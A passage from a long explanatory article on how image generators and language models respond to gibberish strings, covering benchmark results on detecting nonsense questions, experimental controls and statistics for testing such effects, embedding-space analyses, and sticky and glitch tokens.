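They then changed the features to see whether the answers changed. This could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from a model without chat training, yet they also influenced refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training used a distinction the model had already learned.

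Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. On this account, the model can make up an answer when a name seems familiar enough to suppress the refusal but it has no facts to go with the name.

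An invented name that shares pieces with a famous one might remove the model's default refusal, whereas a random string should leave it in place. That prediction goes beyond the evidence, because both studies concern names in readable questions. A name is also a special case because the model identifies it from the rest of the sentence as, say, an athlete's, even if the name is new to the model.

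### Do models point out nonsense?

BullshitBench, a set of questions by Peter Gostev, tests whether language models flag questions that make no sense. According to Arena's account of the benchmark, the current version has 100 questions, built with 13 techniques. Steel.dev reports that 40 of the questions concern software, with 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. The techniques include inventing a plausible framework and applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong.

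Every question in Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* uses real terminology and looks legitimate. One asks about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases, but "pyloric" refers to the outlet of the stomach and has no meaning for databases.

Three language models grade each answer as clear pushback if it identifies the question as incoherent and doesn't go along with it, partial recognition if it raises problems but still engages with the premise, or accepted nonsense if it treats the question as valid. The judges agree about 80% of the time. In Arena's results for 88 configurations, which include models up to early 2026, the rate of clear pushback ranges from 2% to 91%.

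| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 4% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that, before the third quarter of 2025, models from all vendors accepted nonsensical prompts at least half of the time. OpenAI's models have also improved since then. GPT-4o clearly pushed back 12% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.4. Larger models tend to score higher, but DeepSeek V3.2 is bigger than Qwen 3.5 and does far worse. Giving a model more time to reason often doesn't help, and in several families it lowers the score. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, and that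 developers can train them to question it instead.

The ranking partly reflects how models phrase their answers. Ashita Orbis objects in *BullshitBench v2* that the score combines detecting nonsense with refusing to engage with it. A model that notes that a term is not standard and then offers the nearest sensible answer has detected the problem, but it scores lower than one that declines to answer. One of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the top-scoring model, although the other two come from competitors.

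The benchmark provides only indirect evidence about meaningless strings. Every word in the database question has an established meaning, and to reject the question a model has to know enough about medicine and databases to see that the parts don't fit together. "Xqvzkt" has no premise to check, and a model that accepts the database question might still ask what "xqvzkt" means. A model that rejects false premises might also find a meaning in a pseudoword that resembles a real term. A direct test would be to put random strings and pseudowords into otherwise sensible questions and count how often each model invents a definition.

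Image generators usually have no comparable way to indicate that they didn't understand a prompt. Simonen and colleagues note that the default image is currently the only sign of this, and that users may not recognise what it means. They suggest that the interface could highlight words that had little effect on the image, or that the generator could ask for clarification before producing one.

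## How to test whether a response to gibberish is systematic

One picture of a bird is weak evidence for any explanation, so a useful test is one whose result depends on which explanation is correct. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" belongs to a hidden vocabulary, it should mean birds in many different sentences, and DALL-E 2 should write it again when it draws text about birds. If the meaning comes from pieces of real words, the birds should depend on those pieces, and new strings containing them should produce birds too. If the cause is sound symbolism, there should be only a slight change in a quality such as roundness across hundreds of strings with similar letters, and no birds. If DALL-E 2 draws birds by default for strings it doesn't recognize, unrelated strings should produce birds about as often as this one.

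A fifth possibility, based on a conjecture by Daras and Dimakis, is that the string produces birds because of an accident in the text encoder. The string would then keep producing birds, but its pieces would not produce them in other strings.

A researcher has to show that a gibberish string affects the output more than comparable strings do, and then find out which property of the string causes the effect.

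### Strings and controls

The method used to generate strings affects which patterns can appear. A fixed template, like the one in *Kiki or Bouba?*, gives full control over the letters, but the strings all look alike. *Around the world in 60 words* (2023), which describes a vocabulary test for many languages, uses letter statistics. Its program picks each letter according to how often it follows the preceding ones in real words, then rejects results that are real words or have an unusual length. These strings look more natural but contain more pieces of real words. Testing random strings as well helps separate a default response, which should appear for both kinds of string, from meaning borrowed from real words, which should be more common with the natural-looking ones.

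According to *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026), the pseudoword generator Wuggy controls how often pairs of neighbouring sounds occur, but not triples, which also affect how word-like a string seems. The paper's method pairs each real word with a pseudoword that has the same number of sounds and the most similar score for how typical its sound sequence is. Researchers could use the same method to choose controls about as word-like as the string they are testing.

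The next step is to check that nobody uses the strings. Simonen and colleagues looked up their prompts on a website that searches more than 5.8 billion captioned images. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) removed pseudowords that appeared in a dictionary database or a word-frequency list, along with given names and close misspellings of certain words. A thorough search would also cover brands, usernames and other languages. Such a search can't prove that a string is new to DALL-E 2 or Midjourney, because their training data are not public, but it can rule out strings with an obvious meaning.

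Each tested string then needs several kinds of matched control, because no single control removes every feature that might matter. The table gives invented examples for the bird string, all of which keep the lengths of its two words.

| Control | Example | What it would mean if birds were just as common |
|---|---|---|
| Same letters in a different order | Olpapeo sitraveresai | The order of the letters doesn't matter |
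| New first word | Ugodrum vesrreaitais | "Apoploe" isn't necessary |
| New second word | Apoploe kundorvimeks | "vesrreaitais" isn't necessary |
| New string that resembles a species name | Dulmira fenortabilis | Looking like a Latin name may be enough |
| Random letters | Xqzvktj bwpfhgdmrkcn | Birds are probably a default response |

The test needs several examples of each kind, because a control can have associations of its own. The researcher should also run every control through the model's tokenizer, because shuffled letters may form a token from another bird's name.

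### Seeds, sentences and labels

An image generator draws a different picture for each random seed, so testing more seeds gives more precise results. Bent (2024), in *Semantic Approach to Quantifying the Consistency of Diffusion Model Image Generation*, found that 20 images per prompt were enough to bring a measure of the images' similarity within 1% of its value for 100 images. Estimating how often a subject appears takes more images. If a string produces birds 30% of the time, a sample of 20 images will usually give a rate between 10% and 50%, and a sample of 100 will usually give a rate between 21% and 39%.

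The tested string and its controls should use the same list of seeds. In Midjourney, the seed partly determined which default image appeared, so if the string had its own seeds, their effect could be mistaken for an effect of the string. Bent avoided DALL-E 3 partly because its interface rewrites prompts before generating images. This is an even bigger problem with gibberish, because if a language model replaces the string with a description of a bird, the image generator never receives the string.

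Tests of language models also need repeated trials, even at a temperature of 0, the setting that should make answers least random. Chen and colleagues asked five models each two-choice question about a pseudoword three times, reshuffling the questions before each run. All three answers agreed for between 16% and 60% of the questions, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. GPT-4o, at temperature 0, reached only 32% in one condition, so a single answer from it would have been poor evidence of a stable interpretation.

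The carrier sentence, the text around the string, can affect the result too. "A photo of a ..." suggests an object, and "a ... in a nest" strongly suggests a bird. Carriers also affect how similar the pictures are to each other. In *Composition and Deformance*, Wu and Smith (2023) scrambled the word order of texts and gave them to DALL-E mini. The average similarity between pictures of the same text fell by 9.4% for image captions, but by less than 1% for poems and news sentences.

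Tested strings and controls need to appear in the same carrier sentences, preferably several. Researchers can measure what a carrier contributes by replacing the string with a vague word such as "thing". Short, neutral carriers are best for a first test, because a longer sentence gives the generator other things to draw.

Labellers then decide what the pictures show. They should see the pictures from all strings in random order, without the prompts, and choose from categories that the researcher fixed in advance, including "none of these". The instructions need to settle borderline cases, such as whether a winged insect counts as "something that flies". If there are at least two labellers, the researcher can also report how often they agree.

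Randomising the order of options matters in a two-way choice because both people and models can favour one position. *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026) reports experiments in which people chose between two nonwords that differed in a particular letter contrast. The side on which each nonword appeared and the order of trials were both random.

A program such as CLIP can label thousands of pictures, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that generated them. DALL-E 2 generates pictures to fit a CLIP embedding, so a picture could score highly for "bird" in CLIP without looking like a bird to a person. People should check at least a sample of the labels.

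### How a search finds birds by luck

These precautions are not enough if a researcher tries many strings and reports the best ones. Suppose that none of the strings has any effect on how often the generator draws birds, and that labellers find a bird in 4% of control images. The researcher generates ten images for each string and counts three or more birds as a discovery. The probability of this for any one string is

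P(3 or more of 10) = 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) = 1 − 0.665 − 0.277 − 0.052 ≈ 0.006

This result is weak evidence against chance if it came from a search of many strings. A search of 500 strings that have no effect yields 500 × 0.0062 ≈ 3 such results on average, and at least one 96% of the time. A paper that presented only those three strings would show bird rates of 30% or more, compared with 4% for the controls.

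Researchers can rule out most lucky strings by testing each discovery on new images. In 40 new images, a string that first succeeded by luck should produce about 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 birds, and it would produce six or more only about 0.5% of the time. A string with a true rate of 30% would average 12 birds and reach six 99% of the time. Six birds would therefore be a reasonable threshold, provided the researcher chooses the threshold, subject, controls and carriers before generating the images.

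The second count should exclude the original ten images. If a string produced three birds in those ten by chance and the expected 1.6 in the next 40, the combined rate would be 4.6 out of 50, or about 9%. That is more than twice the control rate, and the excess comes entirely from selecting the string based on its first ten images.

Looking for many subjects at once makes the problem worse. If ten subjects each appear in 4% of control images, the same search of 500 strings yields about 31 discoveries instead of three. Broad subjects are especially easy to find. If 20% of control images contain an animal, 32% of strings, or about 161, will show animals in at least three of their ten images. When researchers look at the pictures first and then name what they have in common, it isn't clear how many subjects they could have named.

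Statistical corrections can help if the researcher knows the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest and divides the usual 5% threshold by that number. With 500 strings and ten subjects there are 5,000 tests, so a result passes only if its probability of arising by chance is 0.00001 or less. At a control rate of 4%, the subject must then appear in at least six of ten images rather than three. Gjølbye and colleagues use two less strict methods for different parts of their analysis. Holm's correction limits the chance of making any false discovery, while the Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results that pass. All these corrections fail if the count leaves out strings that the researcher tried and discarded.

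The strings that Daras and Dimakis found are hard to judge without control rates. For example, "Contarra" produced bugs in about half of its images. That would be far more than chance would explain if bugs appeared in 4% of control images, but not if the model often drew bugs by default.

Generating new images from the same string can show that the first result wasn't a chance set of pictures, but the string's position in the encoder may still be a coincidence. If the encoder happens to place one of the 500 strings near "bird", that string will keep producing birds in any number of new images. The result is real, but it reveals little about gibberish in general. To support a general explanation, the researcher has to use it to construct new strings and predict what they will produce.

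### Measuring consistency

Counting birds requires a subject to count. To find strings with an unusually stable output of any kind, researchers can measure how alike the outputs are. For n images of a string s, with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the consistency score is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs:

C(s) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

Three images with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a score of 0.8. Twenty images form 190 pairs. The same formula works for a language model's texts, with embeddings from a text encoder.

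The score means little by itself. Bent computed it with CLIP for 100 ordinary prompts, and the average was 0.889 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.934 for another generator, PixArt-α. A score of 0.85 for gibberish would therefore be below the average for ordinary prompts in either model. The score also depends on how easily people can picture a word. In Wu and Smith's experiment with DALL-E mini, it had a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings of this.

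Different encoders also give different scores. Wu and Smith used ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, uses an image-similarity model called DreamSim. If a string gets a high consistency score from CLIP but not from another encoder, the result may reflect a peculiarity of CLIP.

A permutation test compares the score with those of the matched controls. If the tested string is no different from its m controls, each of the m + 1 strings is equally likely to have the highest score. With r for the number of controls that score at least as high as the tested string, the p-value is

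p = (r + 1) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 controls score at least as high as the tested string, p is 3/100, or 0.03. With only nine controls, p cannot fall below 0.1, however consistent the tested string is.

To test a whole group of strings, each with its own controls, the researcher computes the average difference between the tested strings and their controls. A program then repeatedly picks one string at random from each matched set, treats it as the tested one, and recomputes the average difference. If r of R random repetitions give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (r + 1) / (R + 1). Gjølbye and colleagues also use this formula, and in one test they shuffle labels only among words of similar length so that length can't produce the result.

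The program has to shuffle strings rather than individual pictures. Almost any two strings will produce slightly different pictures, so with enough pictures per string, a test that shuffled pictures would nearly always find a significant difference. That would show that the generator responds to its input, but not that the tested string is unusual.

### Why consistency can't tell an association from a default

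A high consistency score can come from a default response to all the strings or from a distinct response to each one. Suppose a tested string and all its controls score 0.90. The researcher can compare pictures across strings, using different seeds so that a shared starting point doesn't make them look alike. If pictures for different strings also have a similarity of about 0.90, the generator is drawing much the same thing every time. If the similarity across strings is only 0.60, each string has its own stable subject.

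Comparing the scores with those of controls doesn't fully solve this problem. Some controls may contain a piece of a real word that changes some of their pictures, which lowers their consistency. A string with no such piece would produce the default every time and easily score higher, so the permutation test would give a significant result for the string that had the least effect on the pictures.

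Subtracting the response that all the strings share reduces this risk. Gjølbye and colleagues did this with vectors for words drawn onto photographs. Before the subtraction, the shared response made up a median of 88% of the vectors' mean squared length across 14 models. For generated pictures, the researcher could average the embeddings of the control pictures with a given seed and subtract that average from the embedding of the tested string's picture with the same seed. This would mostly remove a default that all the strings share, but an association with birds would remain. The researcher would still need the labelled rates to identify the subject.

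### Finding the cause

Once the string has passed these tests, the researcher can change one thing at a time to find out why it works. The simplest change is to swap a single token, such as "apo", for one of similar length and frequency. The researcher can also add "apo" to unrelated strings and see whether birds appear more often.

Two tokens can also reinforce each other. Suppose that birds appear in 4% of pictures with neither "apo" nor "plo", 25% with only "apo", 20% with only "plo", and 60% with both. Adding the separate increases to the base rate gives 4 + 21 + 16 = 41%, which is less than 60%, so the combination has an extra effect. If neither token had any effect alone, the explanation based on pieces of real words would look much weaker, even if both tokens were needed to produce birds.

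Swapping a token also changes the letters, so the researcher should try splitting the original string into different tokens as well. A seven-letter word has six gaps between letters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to split the word. Only splits whose pieces are all in the model's vocabulary are usable. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes how to draw at random from all the possible splits of a text.

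In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such unusual splits on three chat models and 20 benchmarks. With random splits, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. Performance generally fell as the pieces became smaller. Models without chat training could not write sensible replies when the text was split into single letters. They tended to respond as if it were full of misspellings, and one began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear".

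An unusual split can therefore disrupt a model even when the text has a clear meaning, so a test of "Apoploe" also needs real bird names split into equally small pieces. These results come from language models. CLIP's text encoder, which has no chat training, may be less robust.

Moving the string to another sentence tests whether its meaning is stable. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" means birds, "two apoploe vesrreaitais asleep on a sofa" should also produce birds. This test also needs control strings in the same sentence, because a sofa might suggest cats for any invented name. Success would be evidence against a default output, since known words usually override a default. It wouldn't distinguish a hidden vocabulary from pieces of real words, because the string contains the same pieces in any sentence.

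Testing the same gibberish on a second model is most informative when the researcher knows what the two models share. If two generators use the same text encoder and both produce birds, the encoder is probably responsible. If a model with a different encoder and different training data also produces birds, an accident in one encoder is unlikely to explain the result. Pieces of Latin bird names in the prompt could still explain it, because both models may have learned them. Successive versions of one generator are less useful, since they can share training data and default images.

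Changing a model's internal activations, the values it computes between input and output, can locate the effect more precisely. In activation patching, researchers run the encoder on both the tested string and a control, copy the vector at one layer and position from the tested run into the control run, and generate an image from the result. Because CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right, copying the vector for an opening "apo" transfers no information about later tokens. If the patched control run then produces birds, that token is sufficient to produce them, at least in this sentence. Copying the end marker's vector from the last layer would be much less informative, because it could produce birds no matter what caused them in the tested run.

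The researcher can also replace the string's vectors with the average of the vectors from many control strings. If the pictures hardly change, the string contributed little to them, which suggests that the model is giving a default response.

Such experiments need their own controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that methods for explaining neural networks, including causal ones, can produce plausible results even for untrained networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For the bird result, these could include patches from other gibberish strings and arbitrary vectors of the same length. If these patches also produce birds, the intervention may only be disrupting the encoder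 and triggering a default.

Researchers who compare internal vectors can also use an untrained copy of the encoder as a baseline. In Gjølbye and colleagues' study, an untrained vision model placed a word's one-letter variant among its ten nearest neighbours 33% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance. Pictures of similarly spelled words had similar vectors even though the network had learned nothing. A similarity between "Apoploe" and "Apodidae" would be evidence of a learned connection only if it were clearly greater in the trained encoder than in the untrained copy.

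### Which result favours which explanation

Most of these results have more than one possible cause, so the table also lists the main alternative for each.

| Result | Explanation it favours | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject disappears in new images | Luck in the original sample | A change to the model between the two tests |
| Unrelated controls produce the subject about as often | Default response | A carrier sentence that suggests the subject |
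| The string is more consistent than its controls, but nobody has compared the subjects | None in particular | An association or an unusually reliable default |
| New strings with the same pieces produce the subject, and swapping those pieces removes it | Pieces of real words | Letters that the pieces share |
| New tokens for the same letters remove the subject, while real names survive equally small splits | Pieces of real words, as tokens | An accident that depends on the exact token sequence |
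| Many strings with similar letters shift slightly towards round or sharp shapes, whatever their tokens | Sound symbolism | Resemblance to real words for round or sharp things |
| The string works reliably, but its parts do nothing in other strings and the model never writes it again | An accident in the encoder | Pieces that work only in combination |
| The model repeatedly writes the string in pictures about the subject, and the string keeps its meaning in new sentences | Hidden vocabulary | A regular misspelling of a real word |
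| The string produces the same subject in models with different encoders and training data | Pieces of real words | A default that the models happen to share |

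## Where meaningless strings fall in embedding space

Counting birds in pictures tests only a model's output. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its embeddings, which lets them compare thousands of strings without generating pictures. Nonsense strings could have similar embeddings because of their form (they share letters, endings or length) or their meaning (the model treats them as if they referred to similar things).

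### One map for words and nonsense

This line of work began with Chu and colleagues, who used CharacterBERT, which builds one vector for a whole string from its characters. They embedded 40,000 common English words, 40,000 random strings with the same range of lengths, and 20,000 pseudowords from an online generator.

Each embedding has 512 entries, so the researchers used the program UMAP to arrange the strings on a two-dimensional map. They then drew a line across the map in the direction that best captures the difference between random strings and English words, and rescaled positions along it to run from 0 to 1. As a check, they repeated the procedure with another mapping program, t-SNE.

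| Strings | Median position with UMAP | Median position with t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Pseudowords | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Random strings | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The groups overlap, but not by much. Chu and colleagues compared pairs of groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. On the UMAP line, it is 0.94 for English words and random strings, so there is a point below which the share of random strings exceeds the share of English words by 94 percentage points. For English words and pseudowords, the statistic is 0.70.

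A second test did not depend on the map. Chu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on half of the English words and half of the random strings, using the full embeddings, and tested it on the other half. They report an accuracy of 98.9%, but their error counts give a slightly lower figure. The classifier mistook 363 words for random strings and 377 random strings for words. With 20,000 held-out strings of each kind, the accuracy is

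1 − (363 + 377) / 40,000 = 98.15%

An accuracy of 98.9% would allow only 440 errors. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that CharacterBERT separates the two groups almost completely.

Of the 363 words that the classifier got wrong, 270 were compounds or derived words, and 69 were foreign or dialect words such as "hibachi" and "doohickey". These words all have meanings, so the boundary seems to depend on how familiar or typical a string is rather than on whether it means anything. When the classifier had to put the pseudowords on one side of the boundary, it counted 64% of them as words.

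### What a line across a map can show

UMAP finds each string's nearest neighbours in the original space and arranges the strings on a plane so that neighbours stay close together. It receives no information about which strings are real words, so the separation between the groups comes from the embeddings. But to flatten 512 dimensions into two, it has to stretch some distances and compress others.

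The median of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that pseudowords are halfway between English and random strings in CharacterBERT's own space. On the t-SNE map, they are closer to English (a distance of 0.16) than to random strings (0.28). Words and random strings are expected to have different medians, because Chu and colleagues chose the line to capture the difference between them. Pseudowords did not define the line, so their position between the two groups on both maps is more informative.

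Angles on such a map need the same caution. Chu and colleagues drew a second line for concreteness, from abstract words to words for things people can see or touch. It crosses the first line at about 87 degrees, so they conclude that the two properties are largely distinct. They may be right, but directions can be perpendicular on the map without being perpendicular in the original space. Computing both directions from the full embeddings, as Alper and Averbuch-Elor did for CLIP's sharp and round adjectives, would avoid the problem.

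### Order by form

Spelling alone could explain most of the separation between words and random strings. If every letter is equally likely, about 22% of random seven-letter strings contain none of the five vowels, while almost every English word of that length has at least one.

Chu and colleagues tested whether CharacterBERT uses more than letter statistics by training a Markov model on the English words. This much simpler model estimates how likely each character is to follow the preceding ones. Its scores for random strings correlated at 0.4 with the strings' positions on the line, but for English words the correlation was practically zero. The Markov model also separated the two groups less clearly than CharacterBERT did. Chu and colleagues conclude that CharacterBERT has learned something beyond character statistics.

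That is plausible, but the additional information could just be familiarity with strings seen in training, which is different from an ability to interpret new ones. CharacterBERT learned from nearly 40 GB of Reddit posts, which must have contained most of the common English words many times.

The clearest sign of order by form is a cluster of random strings ending in "s", such as "ptfjqs" and "hslxls", which lies apart from most other random strings and closer to English. A final "s" seems to be enough to move a string towards English even when the rest of it doesn't look like a word. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model associates the final "s" with plurals. Similarly, pseudowords ending in "ly", such as "confully" and "artfaly", lie near English adverbs.

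These endings also carry grammatical information, so it is hard to tell whether the model is using spelling or grammar. Words whose endings don't match their grammar could help separate the two. "Bus" and "gas" end in "s" but are singular, while "geese" and "mice" are plural without it. If "ptfjqs" is closer to "bus" and "gas", the model is grouping strings by spelling. If it is closer to "geese" and "mice", the final "s" has given it some of the meaning of a plural. The same test for "confully" would use "family", which ends in "ly" but is not an adverb, and "often", which is an adverb without that ending.

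Longer random strings also tended to be farther from English. A group of short strings with repeated letters, such as "obb" and "gallm", scored closer to English than the pseudowords did. If the order reflected meaning, "gallm" would be unlikely to score closer than a pseudoword like "conquing", which looks like a form of "conquer". Chu and colleagues matched the lengths of the random strings to those of the English words, so length can't explain the gap between those two groups. But they don't mention matching the pseudowords, so length may explain part of where the pseudowords fall. A permutation test that shuffles labels only among strings with the same length and ending would show how much of the order doesn't depend on those two features.

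CLIP's text encoder is also sensitive to form, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to sort news texts by topic while a program searched for the most damaging single-character change. Under this attack, CLIP classified only 44.5% of the texts correctly. Additional training to keep the encoder's embeddings stable raised the figure to 63.3%. An ordinary typing error would do less damage than these deliberately chosen changes.

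### Do language models agree about nonsense?

The order that Chu and colleagues found could be specific to CharacterBERT. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (October 2026) tests whether different language models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. The 16 models include BERT, GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

Vectors from two models can't be compared directly, because they may have different lengths and their entries don't correspond. The study therefore compares distances, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each model, the researchers computed the distance between every two of 750 inputs, defined as one minus the correlation between their vectors. This gives 280,875 distances per model. With D(A) and D(B) for the distances from models A and B, the agreement between the models is the rank correlation

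RSA(A, B) = ρ(D(A), D(B))

A score of 1 means both models rank the pairs in the same order from most to least alike, even if the distances differ. Unrelated arrangements would score about 0. The table gives the average over pairs of models.

| Input | Real word meanings | Sentence structure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| Sentences with one noun, verb or adjective replaced by a pseudoword | Mostly | Yes | 0.48 |
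| Shuffled content words | Yes | No | 0.38 |
| Jabberwocky sentences | No | Yes | 0.34 |
| Shuffled pseudowords | No | No | 0.31 |

Natural sentences scored highest, so the models' agreement on them must be at least about 0.48. Compared with the shuffled pseudowords, sentence structure alone adds 0.03 and word meanings alone add 0.07. Together they add at least 0.17, more than the 0.10 sum of their separate effects. Much of the models' extra agreement about ordinary language therefore depends on real words appearing in real sentences.

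The score of 0.31 for shuffled pseudowords is more surprising, because these lists have neither meaning nor grammar. The study uses natural sentences as its baseline and does not report how much agreement the lists' surface form alone would produce. Zero, the score for unrelated arrangements, is too low a baseline, because two models could exceed it by agreeing on which lists are long, for example.

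A less obvious problem is that the researchers replaced every occurrence of a word with the same pseudoword. If "dog" became "dask", every sentence about a dog produced a list containing "dask", and any model that registers the repetition would place those lists closer together. Two models could thus agree about nonsense because both detect shared letters or tokens. A better baseline would be the distances computed from a simple count of shared letter groups. Using a new pseudoword for each occurrence would remove the repetition.

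Results across layers suggest that agreement about form comes early. On a second set of inputs, which people wrote for an earlier experiment, the earliest layers showed at least as much agreement for shuffled pseudowords as for sentences. Sentences produced more agreement only in later layers. The differences between the conditions that lacked meaning, structure or both were smaller on this set than on the first.

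Even for natural text, models agree more on the overall layout than on which inputs are closest together. For web texts, agreement was about 0.53 across all pairs, but about 0.10 when the researchers counted only the nearest 0.5% of the collection to each text. If the same is true of nonsense, the English word nearest to "Apoploe" could be "bird" in one model and something else in another.

### Why a high cosine similarity can mean little

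Within a single model, the raw similarity between two strings can also mislead. Consider the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is

(3 · 3 + 1 · (−1)) / (√10 · √10) = 0.8

which looks high. But suppose that the average of all the model's embeddings is (3, 0). The large first entry is then something nearly every input shares. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. Relative to the rest of the model's embeddings, the two inputs are opposites.

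The average has to come from many inputs. The average of these two vectors alone would be their midpoint, and subtracting it would always leave two opposite vectors. Random strings may share a direction that English words lack, as CharacterBERT's map suggests. Subtracting the average of English words would leave that direction in place, and unrelated random strings would still look alike. A test of one random string should therefore use the average of other random strings. In the comparison of language models, the researchers likewise subtracted the average embedding before computing any distances.

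The average matters much more in some models than in others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens in the vocabularies of about 40 text encoders. The mean was 0.20 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.84 for instructor-base. A high mean similarity arises when the embeddings lie within a narrow cone instead of spreading out in every direction.

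Suppose that a nonsense string has a similarity of 0.8 to "bird". To judge this value, one can compare it with the mean and standard deviation for pairs of tokens:

z = (similarity − mean) / standard deviation

In MiniLM, where the standard deviation is 0.107, a similarity of 0.8 between the string and "bird" would be 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, an unusually close match. In instructor-base, where the standard deviation is 0.023, the same score would be 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, so the string would be less similar to "bird" than two tokens typically are to each other.

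CLIP has a similar problem. Tran and Rossetto cite work showing that its embeddings lie mostly on a thin shell centred away from zero, with texts and images mostly in separate regions. A similarity score between two texts is therefore not comparable with one between a text and an image. In their own tests, changing punctuation or case moved the embedding only a little but changed the search results disproportionately, so two strings can be very close in embedding space and still produce different results.

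### Sticky tokens and glitch tokens

Some tokens distort similarities by themselves. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied what they call sticky tokens. When someone repeatedly inserts such a token into a sentence, the sentence's similarity to other sentences moves towards one particular value, usually the mean similarity between the model's tokens. With u for this mean, a token t is sticky if, for any two sentences s₁ and s₂,

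|cos(s₁, s₂ with t inserted n times) − u| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance that depends on the model. In their tests, n was 8, and they inserted the token at the beginning, at the end or in random places. They found 868 sticky tokens in 40 versions of text encoders. One is "lucrarea", a Romanian word that had this effect in Sentence-T5. About 22% of the tokens contain characters from outside the English alphabet and about 7% are special markers, but the list also includes ordinary English words such as "velvet". Larger models did not consistently have fewer of them.

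The search considered only pairs of sentences whose similarity was below the mean, so the 868 tokens are known mainly to make unrelated sentences look more alike. A nonsense string containing such a token may look similar to "bird", but it will look about equally similar to "car" and "tax return". This would be the embedding equivalent of a default response, and comparing the string with many unrelated words would reveal it.

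The harm from sticky tokens varies by model and task. Inserting them into a collection of medical documents cut Sentence-T5's search score from 28.6 to 13.7, while inserting ordinary tokens left it at 28.5. Across several models and tasks, however, sticky tokens lowered scores by only about two points more than ordinary tokens did, and in a few cases ordinary tokens did more harm. The cause is uncertain. In Sentence-T5, sticky tokens often received more than 40% of the attention from other tokens, which would let them dominate the final vector. Chen, Wang and colleagues conjecture that the narrow cone makes the effect possible, but they have not tested this.

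Glitch tokens, like the "PsyNetMessage" that Simonen and colleagues gave to Midjourney, have a different origin. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), developers usually train a tokenizer separately from the language model and on a smaller collection of text. A string that is common in that collection can get its own token and then hardly ever appear in the model's training data. Training therefore barely adjusts the token's vector, and the token can make the model behave oddly.

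Li and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, examined 7,895 glitch tokens and developed a way to find new ones by looking for clusters in embedding space. Two glitch tokens can therefore be close together even if they share neither letters nor meaning, probably because training barely changed either embedding. This third kind of order depends on the model's training history.

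Most nonsense strings are split into short pieces that are common in ordinary text and have well-trained vectors. A glitch token, by contrast, is a long string that the model receives as a single, unfamiliar unit. Researchers who test nonsense strings should check for glitch tokens, because results from them may not apply to strings made of ordinary pieces.

Researchers have also tried to repair glitch tokens. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports that these tokens cause abnormal activity in a model's attention and other layers, and corrects it by adjusting the values in those layers. *GlitchPatch* (2026) instead splits the affected text into different tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

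### Random characters that help CLIP

Meaningless strings can improve a model's results. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each possible class, such as "A photo of a waffle." Earlier researchers had improved its accuracy by adding descriptions from GPT-3 to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced these descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m").

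In both methods, CLIP scores a class by averaging over several texts. With x for the picture and t₁ to tₙ for the class name with n different additions, the score is

score = (1/n) · Σ cos(x, tᵢ)

Roth and colleagues normally used 30 random additions per class, and every class received the same ones. The table gives average accuracy over eight image datasets for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

| Added to the class name | Accuracy |
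|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and random characters | 58.57% |
| Random characters only | 58.59% |
| Random words only | 58.18% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |

The differences between the first two random methods and the written descriptions are well within the variation between random draws. In two other versions of CLIP, the written descriptions scored slightly higher. With ViT-L/14, for example, they reached 69.14%, compared with 68.95% for random words and characters together and 68.02% for random characters alone.

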